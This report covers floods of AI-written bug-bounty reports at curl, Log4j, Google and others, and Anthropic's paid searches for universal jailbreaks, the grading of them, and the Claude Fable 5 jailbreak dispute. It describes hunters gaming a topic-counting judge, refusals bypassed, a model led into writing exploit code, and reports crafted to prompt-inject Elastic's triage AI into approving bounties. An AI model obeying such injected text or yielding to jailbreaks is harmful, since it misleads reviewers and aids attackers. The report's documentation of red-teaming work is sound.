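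Money can't be the whole explanation, because other projects that paid had no flood. HackerOne compared curl with similar open-source bounty programmes, including those for the programming language Ruby and the web tools Node and Rails. Over four quarters, curl's reports rose sharply while theirs stayed flat or fell slightly. The comparison covers only the number of reports, so it would not show a drop in quality at the other programmes. Still, a hunter who only wanted a quick reward could have tried any of them. curl's fame may have attracted more people, but Stenberg says the exact reason is still unknown.

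Projects without a bounty can also be flooded with low-quality reports. After Stenberg's talk, an audience member said their project had never offered a bounty but had seen a 600% increase in such reports.

Hunters at curl could also still earn credit. One of them reported a bug in how curl checks a website's identity, which the team fixed in December 2025 but did not assign a CVE because an attack was so unlikely. In February, when no reward was at stake any longer, the hunter took the matter to MITRE, which asked the team three times to justify its decision before siding with the team in June. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that engineers at the security company Aisle ran their AI tools on curl for about a year and found flaws that led to 35 CVEs, more than any other group or person has found. Aisle blogged about the results, and the publicity is presumably worth more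 to a company that makes such tools than a $500 bounty.

Before the bounty ended, Stenberg predicted that the best hunters would still report what they found. By November 2026, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 87 in the almost seven years it paid bounties. It might have confirmed more with a bounty, but it still confirmed many without one. The curl project's disclosure policy still rules out any reward.

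The bounty probably attracted many of the invented reports in 2025, and removing it probably helped get rid of them. But the removal reduced the total number of reports for a few weeks at most.

### Log4j kept its bounty

Log4j, the Apache Software Foundation's logging component for Java programs, went through a similar flood and continued to pay bounties. It has its own bounty programme on the platform YesWeHack, and the programme also covers two sister projects. Between July 2024 and November 2025 the programme received 32 reports, about two a month, and published three vulnerabilities as a result. Then 17 reports arrived in December, 20 in January and 13 in February. The maintainer Piotr Karwasz gave these monthly figures to the project's users in *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*. He called the flood effectively a "denial-of-service situation", after attacks that overwhelm a computer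 with requests. Over the same three months, users filed only about 20 ordinary bug reports against Log4j.

Karwasz thought perhaps one report in 20 described even a minor real problem, about the same rate as at curl in 2025. The surge began in December, before curl closed its bounty, so hunters looking for a replacement can't have started it.

Karwasz limited his own time instead of ending the payments. He planned to spend no more than 20% of his Log4j hours on these reports and to sort new ones quickly into serious and questionable. The questionable ones might wait weeks or months. This protects the maintainer's time, but a badly written report of a real flaw could wait just as long.

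The Log4j bounty was still running in April 2026, funded by the Sovereign Tech Resilience programme. Karwasz reports in *Lessons from Log4Shell* that it had by then received 140 reports and produced ten CVEs. Subtracting the earlier figures leaves 108 reports and seven CVEs since the start of December, or about one CVE for every 15 reports. That is slightly better than one in 20, with the bounty still in place, but some of the seven may have come from older reports. Two active maintainers did most of the work on Log4j. The project's security page still advertises the bounty and says that reports ignoring its published assumptions about attackers will not earn one.

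## Google's pause of open-source rewards and studies of AI-written reports

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in most of its own open-source software, even though it employs security engineers to read them and can afford to hire more. Log4j, by comparison, relied mostly on two maintainers to read its reports, and curl on a small security team.

### What Google paused and what it kept open

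Google launched its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program in August 2022 to cover code it gives away, such as the programming language Go and the web toolkit Angular. The two main types of technical flaw it paid for were product vulnerabilities, which are flaws in the software itself, and supply-chain compromises, which are weaknesses in how Google builds or publishes the software, such as a leaked password that would let an attacker release a doctored version. Before the pause, Google offered $500 to $7,500 for a product vulnerability in a flagship project and $3,133.70 to $31,337 for a supply-chain compromise.

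Google warned in March 2026 of a "massive surge in AI-generated reports" (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some reports described a made-up way to trigger the flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes, but in code that an attacker could never reach. Google stopped paying for some flaws in less important projects and asked for stronger proof in others, such as a patch that the project had already accepted. The rule that CSO Online (2026) quoted raised only the standard of proof, and a hunter who used AI could still meet it. CSO Online nevertheless reported that Google would no longer accept any AI-generated submissions, and Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) repeated the claim.

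The stricter rules did not solve the problem. In an October statement quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026), Google blamed a sharp increase in automated reports and said that "the vast majority" of them were invalid. The programme no longer accepts product vulnerabilities, and its reward table lists no amounts for them. Google is still processing reports that arrived before October and may accept some flaws that affect its cloud products through a separate programme. It suggested that hunters try its other reward programmes, or one that pays for security improvements to open-source code.

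Google still welcomes supply-chain reports. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) points to the much wider damage such flaws can do. These reports may also be easier to check, since a reviewer can test whether a leaked password works.

*Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) describes the programme as suspended until 2027. Google has promised only an update in the first quarter of that year, which might not announce a reopening.

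Google did not publish how many reports it received or what share were valid, so we can't tell whether its queue was worse than curl's in 2025. A shortage of money probably didn't cause the pause. SecurityWeek reports that Google paid hunters a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, even though it had cut some rewards for Chrome flaws to a tenth of their former size.

Google may also have more real flaws than it can easily fix. GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, says Google is "completely overwhelmed" by vulnerabilities that AI models have found inside and outside the company, and that this is affecting how it handles Android fixes. Keverenge reports the claim, but GrapheneOS is an outside project, and Google mentions only invalid reports in its statement about the pause.

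### The Internet Bug Bounty stopped for a different reason

By 8 April 2026 (the date of a news article cited in *Copilot or Culprit?*), HackerOne had paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that used to pay people who found bugs in curl. The fund had run since 2012 and paid out more than $1.5 million. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, 80% of its payouts went to people who found flaws and 20% supported repairs.

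HackerOne said that AI was helping people find flaws faster and in more places, and that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted", as quoted in Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts*. It did not blame false reports. A fund that spends four-fifths of its money on finding flaws makes little sense when they have become easy to find and maintainers lack time to fix them. Curl's maintainers were having the same trouble that spring, after they had stopped paying for reports.

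### Companies that kept paying

Other companies also received many more reports. Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026, and most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. According to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*, HackerOne received 46,947 reports that month, 76% more than a year earlier, and about a quarter were valid and exploitable. That share is far higher than curl's 5% in 2025, but people or software still had to reject about 35,000 reports in a month.

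*Agents vs. agents*, from the search software company Elastic, says the company's programme received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, so reading them all would take about 700 to 1,400 hours. A full-time employee works roughly 1,000 hours in six months, so Elastic would need about one extra engineer. That would be inconvenient for a company, but most volunteer projects could not add a full-time engineer.

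Elastic built an AI system to do the first review instead. It costs about $2 per report, and its assessments matched those of the company's engineers on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes. One part of the system analyses the report, and another scores it independently and then checks the analysis for mistakes. If the flaw seems plausible, the system tries to reproduce it on a temporary machine. A person still makes every final decision. Elastic has to protect the system against prompt injection, since a hunter could write a report that tells the AI to raise the severity or approve a bounty.

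GitHub kept its programme open but began to require a working demonstration of the harm, because many of its new reports had no proof of concept or described attacks that would not work in practice, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). In July, GitHub also limited how many reports hunters without a good record could send (GitHub, 2026).

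Paid reviewers gave these companies more choices than curl had. Google could close one programme and keep the rest, and Elastic could build a tool. But they also received extra reports, and all of them had to change how they worked.

### AI makes reports more complete

*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues) is the largest attempt to find out whether AI-written reports are worse than other reports or people just notice the bad ones. It covers 120,918 bug reports that people filed between January 2024 and September 2026 with 100 randomly chosen GitHub projects and the Linux kernel. These were public reports of ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, and most people who filed them were not seeking a bounty.

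A language model labelled each report and the maintainers' replies, a second model repeated the work, and three people settled the disagreements. A report counted as AI-involved if AI had found the bug, AI had helped somebody report a bug they had found themselves, or a maintainer suspected that AI had written the report. Only 3,000 reports met this definition, but their share rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 11.1% in September 2026.

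| | AI-involved reports | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 2,573 characters | 1,636 characters |
| Rated highly complete | 50.7% | 33.8% |
| Valid, among those with a clear verdict | 61.0% | 51.3% |
| No clear verdict | 48.8% | 43.0% |

The AI-involved reports look more valid in this table, but they were more common in recent months and in certain projects. When the researchers compared reports from the same project and quarter, the difference in validity was only 0.4 percentage points, in favour of the other reports. The AI-involved reports were still more likely to be highly complete, by about nine percentage points.

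The odds that maintainers would confirm a report varied with how people had used AI. They were 2.25 times as high if AI had helped to reproduce the bug, and 1.42 times as high if it had helped to diagnose the cause. Help with writing had no detectable effect. These are correlations, and careful people may be more likely to ask an AI model for a test than for help with their writing.

The maintainers rejected eight of the 34 AI-generated reproducers (23.53%), compared with 5.14% of the others. A reproducer is the code or steps meant to make a bug reappear. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because the AI-generated sample is so small. The estimated odds of rejection were about eight times as high for AI-generated reproducers, with a plausible range of three to nineteen times.

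Maintainers confirmed about 26% of the 396 reports of bugs that AI had found by itself and rejected only 12%. The other 62% never got a clear verdict, and fewer than one in five received any reply within 30 days, so we can't say that most of these reports were false. About half came from an AI model reading the source code, so often no user had run into the problem.

The researchers also sent 53 reports about bugs that AI had found. They reran every test on the latest version, checked that they were using the software correctly and had a person answer questions. Maintainers confirmed 37 reports and rejected two. This suggests that checking helps, though these bugs came from fuzzing, which produces a crash that other people can repeat. An AI model that only reads code doesn't produce that evidence.

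### Language models accept too many bad reports

Bounty programmes might save time if a language model could reject bad reports before a person saw them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Reviewers' Lens* on 9,942 public HackerOne reports, of which reviewers had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. The researchers did not separate AI-written reports from the rest.

The researchers asked GPT-5, then one of the best models, to act as an expert reviewer and label each report valid or invalid. On a test set of 1,989 reports, it recognised 91% of the valid ones but only 28% of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy was 82%, lower than the roughly 86% that accepting every report would have scored. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on past HackerOne decisions reached 88% accuracy but caught fewer than half of the invalid reports.

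GPT-5 often failed because it lacked information about what reviewers at a particular programme cared about. A report might describe a genuine leak on a website outside the programme's scope, or point out that the software revealed its version number, which the company didn't regard as secret. Zheng and colleagues sorted the reasons for rejection in the most common category, information leaks, and found many like these. Some reports concerned another company's service, a test password mistaken for a real one, or software that was working as designed.

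The researchers then gave GPT-5 similar past reports, with reviewers' reasons for any rejections. Among reports of information leaks, it caught 86% of the invalid ones, up from 29%, and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. Giving it the list of systems in scope without these examples made it less accurate overall.

Suppose a programme receives 100 reports and 25 are valid, about HackerOne's rate in March 2026. At the study's rates for information leaks, GPT-5 alone would pass about 75 reports to the human reviewers, including 22 of the valid ones. With the examples, it would pass about 33, still including 22 valid ones, which would more than halve the reviewers' work. Either way, the filter would reject about three valid reports. Real results could be worse, because the study covered only public reports and companies rarely publish their worst ones.

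Elastic's AI system improved as engineers added rules about what the company's products are supposed to do, which supports the idea that local knowledge matters. A small open-source project may not have thousands of old decisions to learn from, or anyone with time to write the rules.

### Good writing is no longer a useful clue

Reviewers used to take a clear, well-organised report as a sign that the hunter had done some work, as the maintainers on huntr did with detail. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, argue that language models have weakened this signal, since anyone can now produce a report in the right style. *Copilot or Culprit?* found that help with writing made reports no more likely to be valid, which fits that argument.

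A report's completeness is still useful evidence, however. Among the reports in that study that got a clear verdict, maintainers confirmed 60% of the highly complete ones and 38% of the least complete. These figures cover all reports, the great majority of which had no known AI involvement. Naming the affected part of the program and the conditions that trigger the bug still helps, and a maintainer can check those details. Fluent prose and neat headings are much weaker evidence that the bug is real.

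Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, Google's guide for the people who review Chrome reports, reflects this change. It tells reviewers to skip to the code and ignore the prose at first. They should look for a simple proof of concept that could plausibly work, or a believable record of a crash, and they may close an AI-written report that has neither. The guide warns that AI models will invent convincing but impossible routes through the program to a flaw.

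The guide also lists signs that AI wrote a report, including emojis in the code, references to functions that don't exist and long explanations of things any researcher would know. Reviewers can verify some of these as errors, but style alone is a weaker basis for suspicion. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, maintainers suspected AI use in 96 reports where it wasn't confirmed, and these were not significantly less likely to be valid than other reports from the same project and quarter. But with so few reports, the study could have missed a real difference.

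If reviewers can't judge the writing, they may rely more on who submitted the report. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports that received different decisions. In 60% of the pairs the hunter with the higher reputation got the better result, and in 25% the hunter with the lower reputation did. The researchers suggest reviewers may be more lenient towards people they trust. But hunters gain reputation when reviewers accept their reports, so some of the pattern would appear even if reviewers never looked at the names. Some pairs also involved different companies, which could reasonably disagree about whether the same flaw mattered.

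### Does it matter whether the reports are valid?

Katie Moussouris, who started bounty programmes at Microsoft and for the US government, thinks the main problem is "the sheer volume of reports, valid or otherwise" (Computer Weekly, *Vulnerability reports*). She says few organisations could keep up even when people did all the searching. She also thinks a small payment is enough to attract hunters who use AI, because their labour costs so little.

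HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins replied in the same article that curl was unusual and that most of HackerOne's customers pay for staff and AI tools to filter reports first. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Elastic's figures suggest that a company can keep up with reading its reports this way.

*Copilot or Culprit?* gives Moussouris some support. Among AI-involved reports with a clear verdict, the valid share rose by nearly five percentage points a quarter. But the share with no clear verdict also grew, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, though some of the 2026 reports were only weeks old when the researchers stopped collecting replies. Maintainers also took about 0.46 more actions on reports in which AI had helped a person than on comparable reports, on top of an average of about two.

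But the researchers also found that the total number of bug reports stayed fairly steady across the study's 101 projects while the share involving AI grew, so AI doesn't seem to flood every channel for reporting bugs. However, they excluded GitHub projects with more than 4,000 issues over the period, which may have left out some of the worst floods. Trends can also differ for security reports. Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026) describes one open-source maintainer who receives 20 to 40 security reports a week, nearly all written by AI.

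Moussouris is probably right that valid reports can overwhelm a team, as they nearly did curl's maintainers. But what a programme can do about a flood still depends on whether the reports are valid. A filter like the one Zheng and colleagues tested could remove many of the reports that Google complained about, but it would do little for the projects behind the Internet Bug Bounty, which needed people to write patches. Neither study measured how many hours reviewers spent, so we can't use them to estimate how many reports a team of a given size could handle.

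## Anthropic's paid searches for universal jailbreaks

Since August 2024, Anthropic has paid people to search for universal jailbreaks of Claude, its family of AI models. A universal jailbreak works on a whole set of forbidden questions. One search was open to anyone for a week and drew more than 300,000 chats, but only four teams finished it.

### The invited programme of August 2024

Anthropic's first search offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards that the company had not yet released. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions an earlier programme that paid invited researchers for safety problems in the company's released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore slightly overstates how new the idea was when it says that, at the time of the announcement, no technology company had a formal process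 for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

The safeguards were classifiers, separate AI models that check the user's messages and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. Hunters received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten, and hunters who got fewer answers earned less.

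Anyone could apply, but Anthropic chose who took part. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper on the safeguards, reports 800 applications and 405 invitations. Claude scored the applicants' written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Only about 183 of those invited became active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

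Over two months, these hunters spent an estimated 4,720 hours and sent 113 reports, or about 42 hours per report. The estimate relies partly on the hunters' own accounts of their time and may be too high. Even the low end of the researchers' range, 3,242 hours, gives about 29 hours per report. The people who sent curl reports of invented flaws probably spent far less time on each one.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes and about $3,000 for surveys on how long people had worked. The target was difficult because this early version of the safeguards refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for a product Anthropic could sell.

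### How Claude marked the answers

To grade the answers, Anthropic needed a rubric of what a dangerous answer would contain. For each forbidden question, its researchers collected five answers from a model without safeguards. A language model listed the topics each answer covered and merged the lists into a rubric. HackerOne's staff used Claude to count how many of those topics appeared in a hunter's answer.

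An answer passed if it covered at least half as many topics as the unguarded model covered on average, rounded up. For example, one rubric had 12 topics, and the unguarded model covered an average of 9.2. Half of that is 4.6, so a hunter's answer had to cover at least five. HackerOne told hunters which answers had passed, and for most of the programme hunters could revise each report once.

Hunters also had to give the ID of each message. If at least two answers passed, Anthropic retrieved the original conversation from its own records and graded it again. This made it hard to invent evidence. Curl's maintainers had no such records to check when a hunter sent them a fake debugging log.

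The automated judge could be fooled because it counted topics. If the forbidden question had been how to bake bread, an essay on the history of bakeries could have earned five points by mentioning flour, yeast, kneading, rising times and oven temperatures, without containing a recipe. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful hunters mainly exploited the marking rather than defeating the safeguards. The researchers read two submissions that scored 5 and 8 out of 12 and judged both less useful to a wrongdoer than an answer given without safeguards, which had scored 10.

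In later automated tests, the researchers added a second step in which a model judged whether the answer actually addressed the question, and found that this reduced the number of harmless answers marked as harmful. The bounty programme lacked this step, so a person had to read the high-scoring answers to see whether they were useful.

People also had to work out why an attack had succeeded. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but Anthropic found that a mistake in its own software had let users see a little more text after a classifier had flagged the answer. The flaw was real, but it was in the ordinary code around the classifiers. A judge that only compared answers with a rubric could not have distinguished it from a jailbreak.

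### The open challenge of February 2025

Anthropic published the paper in early 2025 and invited the public to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3 to 10 February. Entrants did not have to apply. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automated judge decided whether an answer was detailed enough to pass.

At first Anthropic offered no money. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes a complaint on Twitter that the company was getting the community to do its work "with no reward". On 5 February, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

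Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work, or nearly 900 interactions and 11 hours per person. But a chart in the post shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count probably leaves out everyone who tried that level and failed.

Nobody finished in the first five days. On 9 February, Anthropic researcher Jan Leike announced that one participant had passed all eight levels but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder (2025). By the end of the next day, four teams had finished.

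Anthropic then ruled that one of the four teams had used a universal jailbreak. It considered another team's method borderline, because the method needed substantial changes for some questions and the team had to supply parts of the last answer itself. The other two teams had used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Under the published rules, two of the four teams would have received nothing, but Anthropic paid them as well, which brought the total payout to $55,000.

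The automated judge was a version of Claude that compared each answer with one from an unguarded model. It refused to grade about 1% of answers overall and 10% of answers to the fourth question. Dangerous text probably triggered some of these refusals, since Anthropic's remedy included switching to a model without safeguards. Most entrants who got a refusal ran the judge again.

Anthropic later calculated that 0.26% of the judge's results would have been different on a second run. Its staff also re-marked the work of two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth, and the number of finishers stayed at four. These checks mostly concerned answers that the judge had wrongly rejected. Anthropic did not publish how often the judge passed answers that would be useless to a wrongdoer, which had been the main problem in 2024.

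### From 300,000 chats to a handful of claims

Hunters in a code programme decide for themselves when a finding is good enough to send, but entrants in the February challenge had to satisfy the automated judge eight times before they could claim a prize. More than 300,000 interactions produced four such claims. If we add the two people whose work Anthropic re-marked, its staff looked closely at the work of about six entrants or teams.

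The number of claims that reached a person is probably higher, because the demonstration had a feedback form for reporting jailbreaks and Anthropic did not say how many people used it. But even 300 messages would have been one for every thousand interactions. Failed attempts used computing time but almost no staff time, and Anthropic published the results three days after the challenge closed.

This worked because Anthropic had chosen the questions in advance and had answers produced without safeguards to compare with. The challenge had no level for an entrant who got Claude to do something dangerous outside those questions. It also lasted only a week and promised prizes only to the first finishers. A permanent offer that paid for every success might attract more people and lead to more arguments about what counts as a success.

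### Vetted programmes with larger rewards

Anthropic went back to invitations for its next search, in May 2025. It offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, again on weapons questions (Anthropic, 2025). Hunters from the 2024 programme took part, and others with jailbreaking experience could apply. The programme closed on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic moved the participants to a successor programme, which tested the classifiers on the new Claude Opus 4 and still accepted applications. The top reward later rose to $35,000.

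*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) groups the results by the system that hunters attacked, not by programme. The first system in the table below is probably the one from May 2025, since it protected the same model. A "high-risk" finding was a method that got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an answer from an unguarded model.

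| Safeguards tested | Attempts | High-risk findings | Attempts per finding | Findings that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| New design, on Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version, on Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Final version, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

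Across the four systems, hunters made about 1.7 million attempts and produced 21 high-risk findings, or about one for every 80,000 attempts. The later systems look stronger, but one or two more or fewer findings would change their rates a good deal. Experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, so a zero in the last column does not prove that none existed.

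Some vetted participants may have joined to get free use of an expensive AI model rather than to find jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore excluded from their totals anyone who had 5% or less of their messages blocked by the classifiers. Anthropic had been giving participants credits to spend on its models, but for the last two systems it gave them access to a dedicated test version instead, partly to prevent misuse. Code bounties have no real equivalent of this problem, since software such as curl is already free to use.

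Anthropic also raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut those for methods that worked on fewer questions. Hunters earned a 5% bonus for each answer that was at least three-quarters as detailed as the unguarded model's, which gave them a reason to keep improving answers that had barely passed. They had to record how they developed the attack and how long it took.

The researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave hunters the old ones, with their rubrics, to practise on. Cunningham and colleagues found that sharing the rubrics improved the reports and made them easier to evaluate, although hunters in 2024 had exploited the marking. Perhaps many of the weaker reports had come from people who did not know how much detail Anthropic wanted.

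Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported more than 1,000 hours of testing in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. Testers had spent 1,736 hours on the final version of the classifiers in the table. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that after the launch a researcher publicly claimed to have broken the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic disputed the claim. When Anthropic made the model available again that summer, it opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Anthropic did not mention a reward in its announcement.

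### Was feedback the reason for invitations?

Anthropic said in both 2024 and May 2025 that it restricted entry so it could give hunters timely feedback. In 2024 it also said it planned to open the programme more broadly later.

Slow replies were the biggest complaint among the bug hunters Akgul and colleagues surveyed. Hunters in Anthropic's 2024 programme also needed to know which answers had passed before they could use their one revision. The programme received 113 reports, about two a day, each with up to ten long answers to mark. Reports arriving at about half that rate exhausted curl's maintainers, although they also had to fix the bugs they confirmed.

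But the February challenge gave every entrant quick feedback without limiting entry. Claude could do most of the marking, so marking can't have made invitations necessary. People still had to decide whether a method was universal, notice answers that exploited the rubric and trace unexpected successes to their cause. Anthropic could reasonably have worried about how much of that work an open programme would create, especially if it paid for partial successes.

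Anthropic probably had reasons for choosing its hunters besides saving time on reading reports. It scored applicants for ethics as well as skill, told the 2024 participants how the safeguards worked and let them attack an unreleased system. A company might want to know who has that kind of access. Still, Anthropic let anyone ask the February demonstration about chemical weapons, so it accepted some of the risk of unvetted participants for a week.

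We can't tell how much the invitations improved the reports. Anthropic has not run the same programme with and without vetting, and in the one open challenge an automated judge rejected weak attempts before anyone could write them up.

### Rejected reports and the public form

Anthropic has published a count of rejected reports for only one of these searches, the 2024 programme. Sharma and colleagues set aside 28 of the 113 reports. Reviewers had marked 17 as not applicable, nine were about the wrong subject, and hunters had replaced two with revised versions.

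That leaves 85 reports, or 75%, compared with a valid rate below 5% at curl in 2025. The comparison favours Anthropic's programme, because the 85 reports were in scope but did not all succeed. Only nine reports, or 8%, got passing answers to more than six of the ten questions, and none got all ten. The valid rate was therefore 75%, 8% or zero, depending on what counts as valid. Even so, only a quarter of the reports were clearly unusable, which is a better result than curl's.

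For the later programmes, Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts and high-risk findings but not failed reports. The 21 high-risk findings might have come from 30 reports or from 3,000, so we can't tell how much work the reviewers had.

On 22 May 2025, the day it started the successor programme, Anthropic also opened a separate form for the public to report universal jailbreaks seen on social media or public forums, if the jailbreaks helped with biological weapons. The form, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, does not require an invitation or mention a reward. Data on these reports could show whether an open, unpaid channel for jailbreaks fills up with weak reports, but Anthropic does not appear to have published how many it received, how many were real or what it did about them.

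In its description of its safeguards, Anthropic says it also pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for public jailbreaks, so it does not depend on the form to learn about them.

Anthropic's ordinary security bounty covers its code and infrastructure but not jailbreaks. In the May 2026 version of its rules, Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks instead, with enough detail for staff to reproduce the problem. Reports of code flaws must include a working proof of concept, and staff may close false or theoretical AI-written reports as "Not Applicable". A hunter loses reputation points when that happens, but there is no such penalty for emailing a worthless jailbreak.

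## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 and the attempt to grade jailbreaks

In its paid searches for jailbreaks, Anthropic chose the forbidden questions in advance and graded the answers against a rubric. The people who claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 chose their own questions, and nobody had agreed on what would count as success. Within four days of the model's launch, the US government had ordered restrictions on it and Anthropic had switched it off.

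### Launch, recall and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that defend software against attack. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic guarded it with classifiers. When a classifier blocks a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

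Public claims of a jailbreak appeared within days. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

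The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

At least three claims about Fable 5 circulated that month. They are easy to confuse, but they came from different people and relied on different evidence.

### Pliny's screenshots

The best-known claim came from a person who publishes jailbreaks under the name Pliny the Liberator. Shortly after the launch, Pliny wrote on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5, and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. They also published what they said were the model's internal instructions.

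Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A spokesperson said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, already public information. Pliny had got past the model's own refusals, a known weakness of nearly all language models. The classifiers, which guard against the worst dangers, run separately, and he had not bypassed them. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce dangerous material.

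Anyone could read Pliny's screenshots and judge whether the information was public. But a screenshot is poor evidence of which model wrote an answer, especially when Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable 5 after a blocked request. Anthropic did not say that this switch explained the answers it disowned. Outsiders could not check, but Anthropic could consult its own records, since it had begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks.

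The two sides also used the word "jailbreak" differently. Anthropic lists training a model to refuse dangerous requests among its defences, so getting past a refusal defeats a safeguard in the ordinary sense. The spokesperson used the word only for methods that bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. On 30 June, Anthropic used it more broadly when it described the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far as "minor", which is easier to defend than saying there had been none.

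### The Amazon report

Researchers at Amazon made a narrower claim. They found a method that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says the government imposed the export controls after learning of this report. On the day of the order, however, officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, and the company had to work out which report they probably meant.

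Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, at least eight, could also produce the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, an attacker who used the Amazon method on Fable 5 could have got the same help from a cheaper model.

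Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert to have read it. The researchers had tested three Claude models on open-source code with known CVEs and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their first request, and they needed several manual steps to get their result. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris concluded that this was "not a guardrail bypass", because the model had only done the repair and testing work that defenders do every day. Kahn (2026) summarised her view a little differently in Fortune, writing that she considered the jailbreak easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

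Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. They too said that other models, including Kimi, could reproduce the results, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report, so they could not have checked it. Their letter is still good evidence of what AI models could generally do by June 2026.

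Anthropic's position was less absolute than Moussouris's. It accepted that the method had got through the classifiers. However, it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that they would catch more of the dangerous ones. It calls these probably harmless requests the safety margin. A method that only gets answers to requests in this margin has bypassed the classifiers without obtaining anything they were really meant to protect.

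Officials reportedly reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That is a fair argument about whether the safeguards can fail, but a much weaker one about what an adversary would gain, because export controls on Fable 5 did not affect Kimi. Senator Mark Warner, who supports some restrictions on AI exports, told CyberScoop that such decisions needed clear rules and consistent standards.

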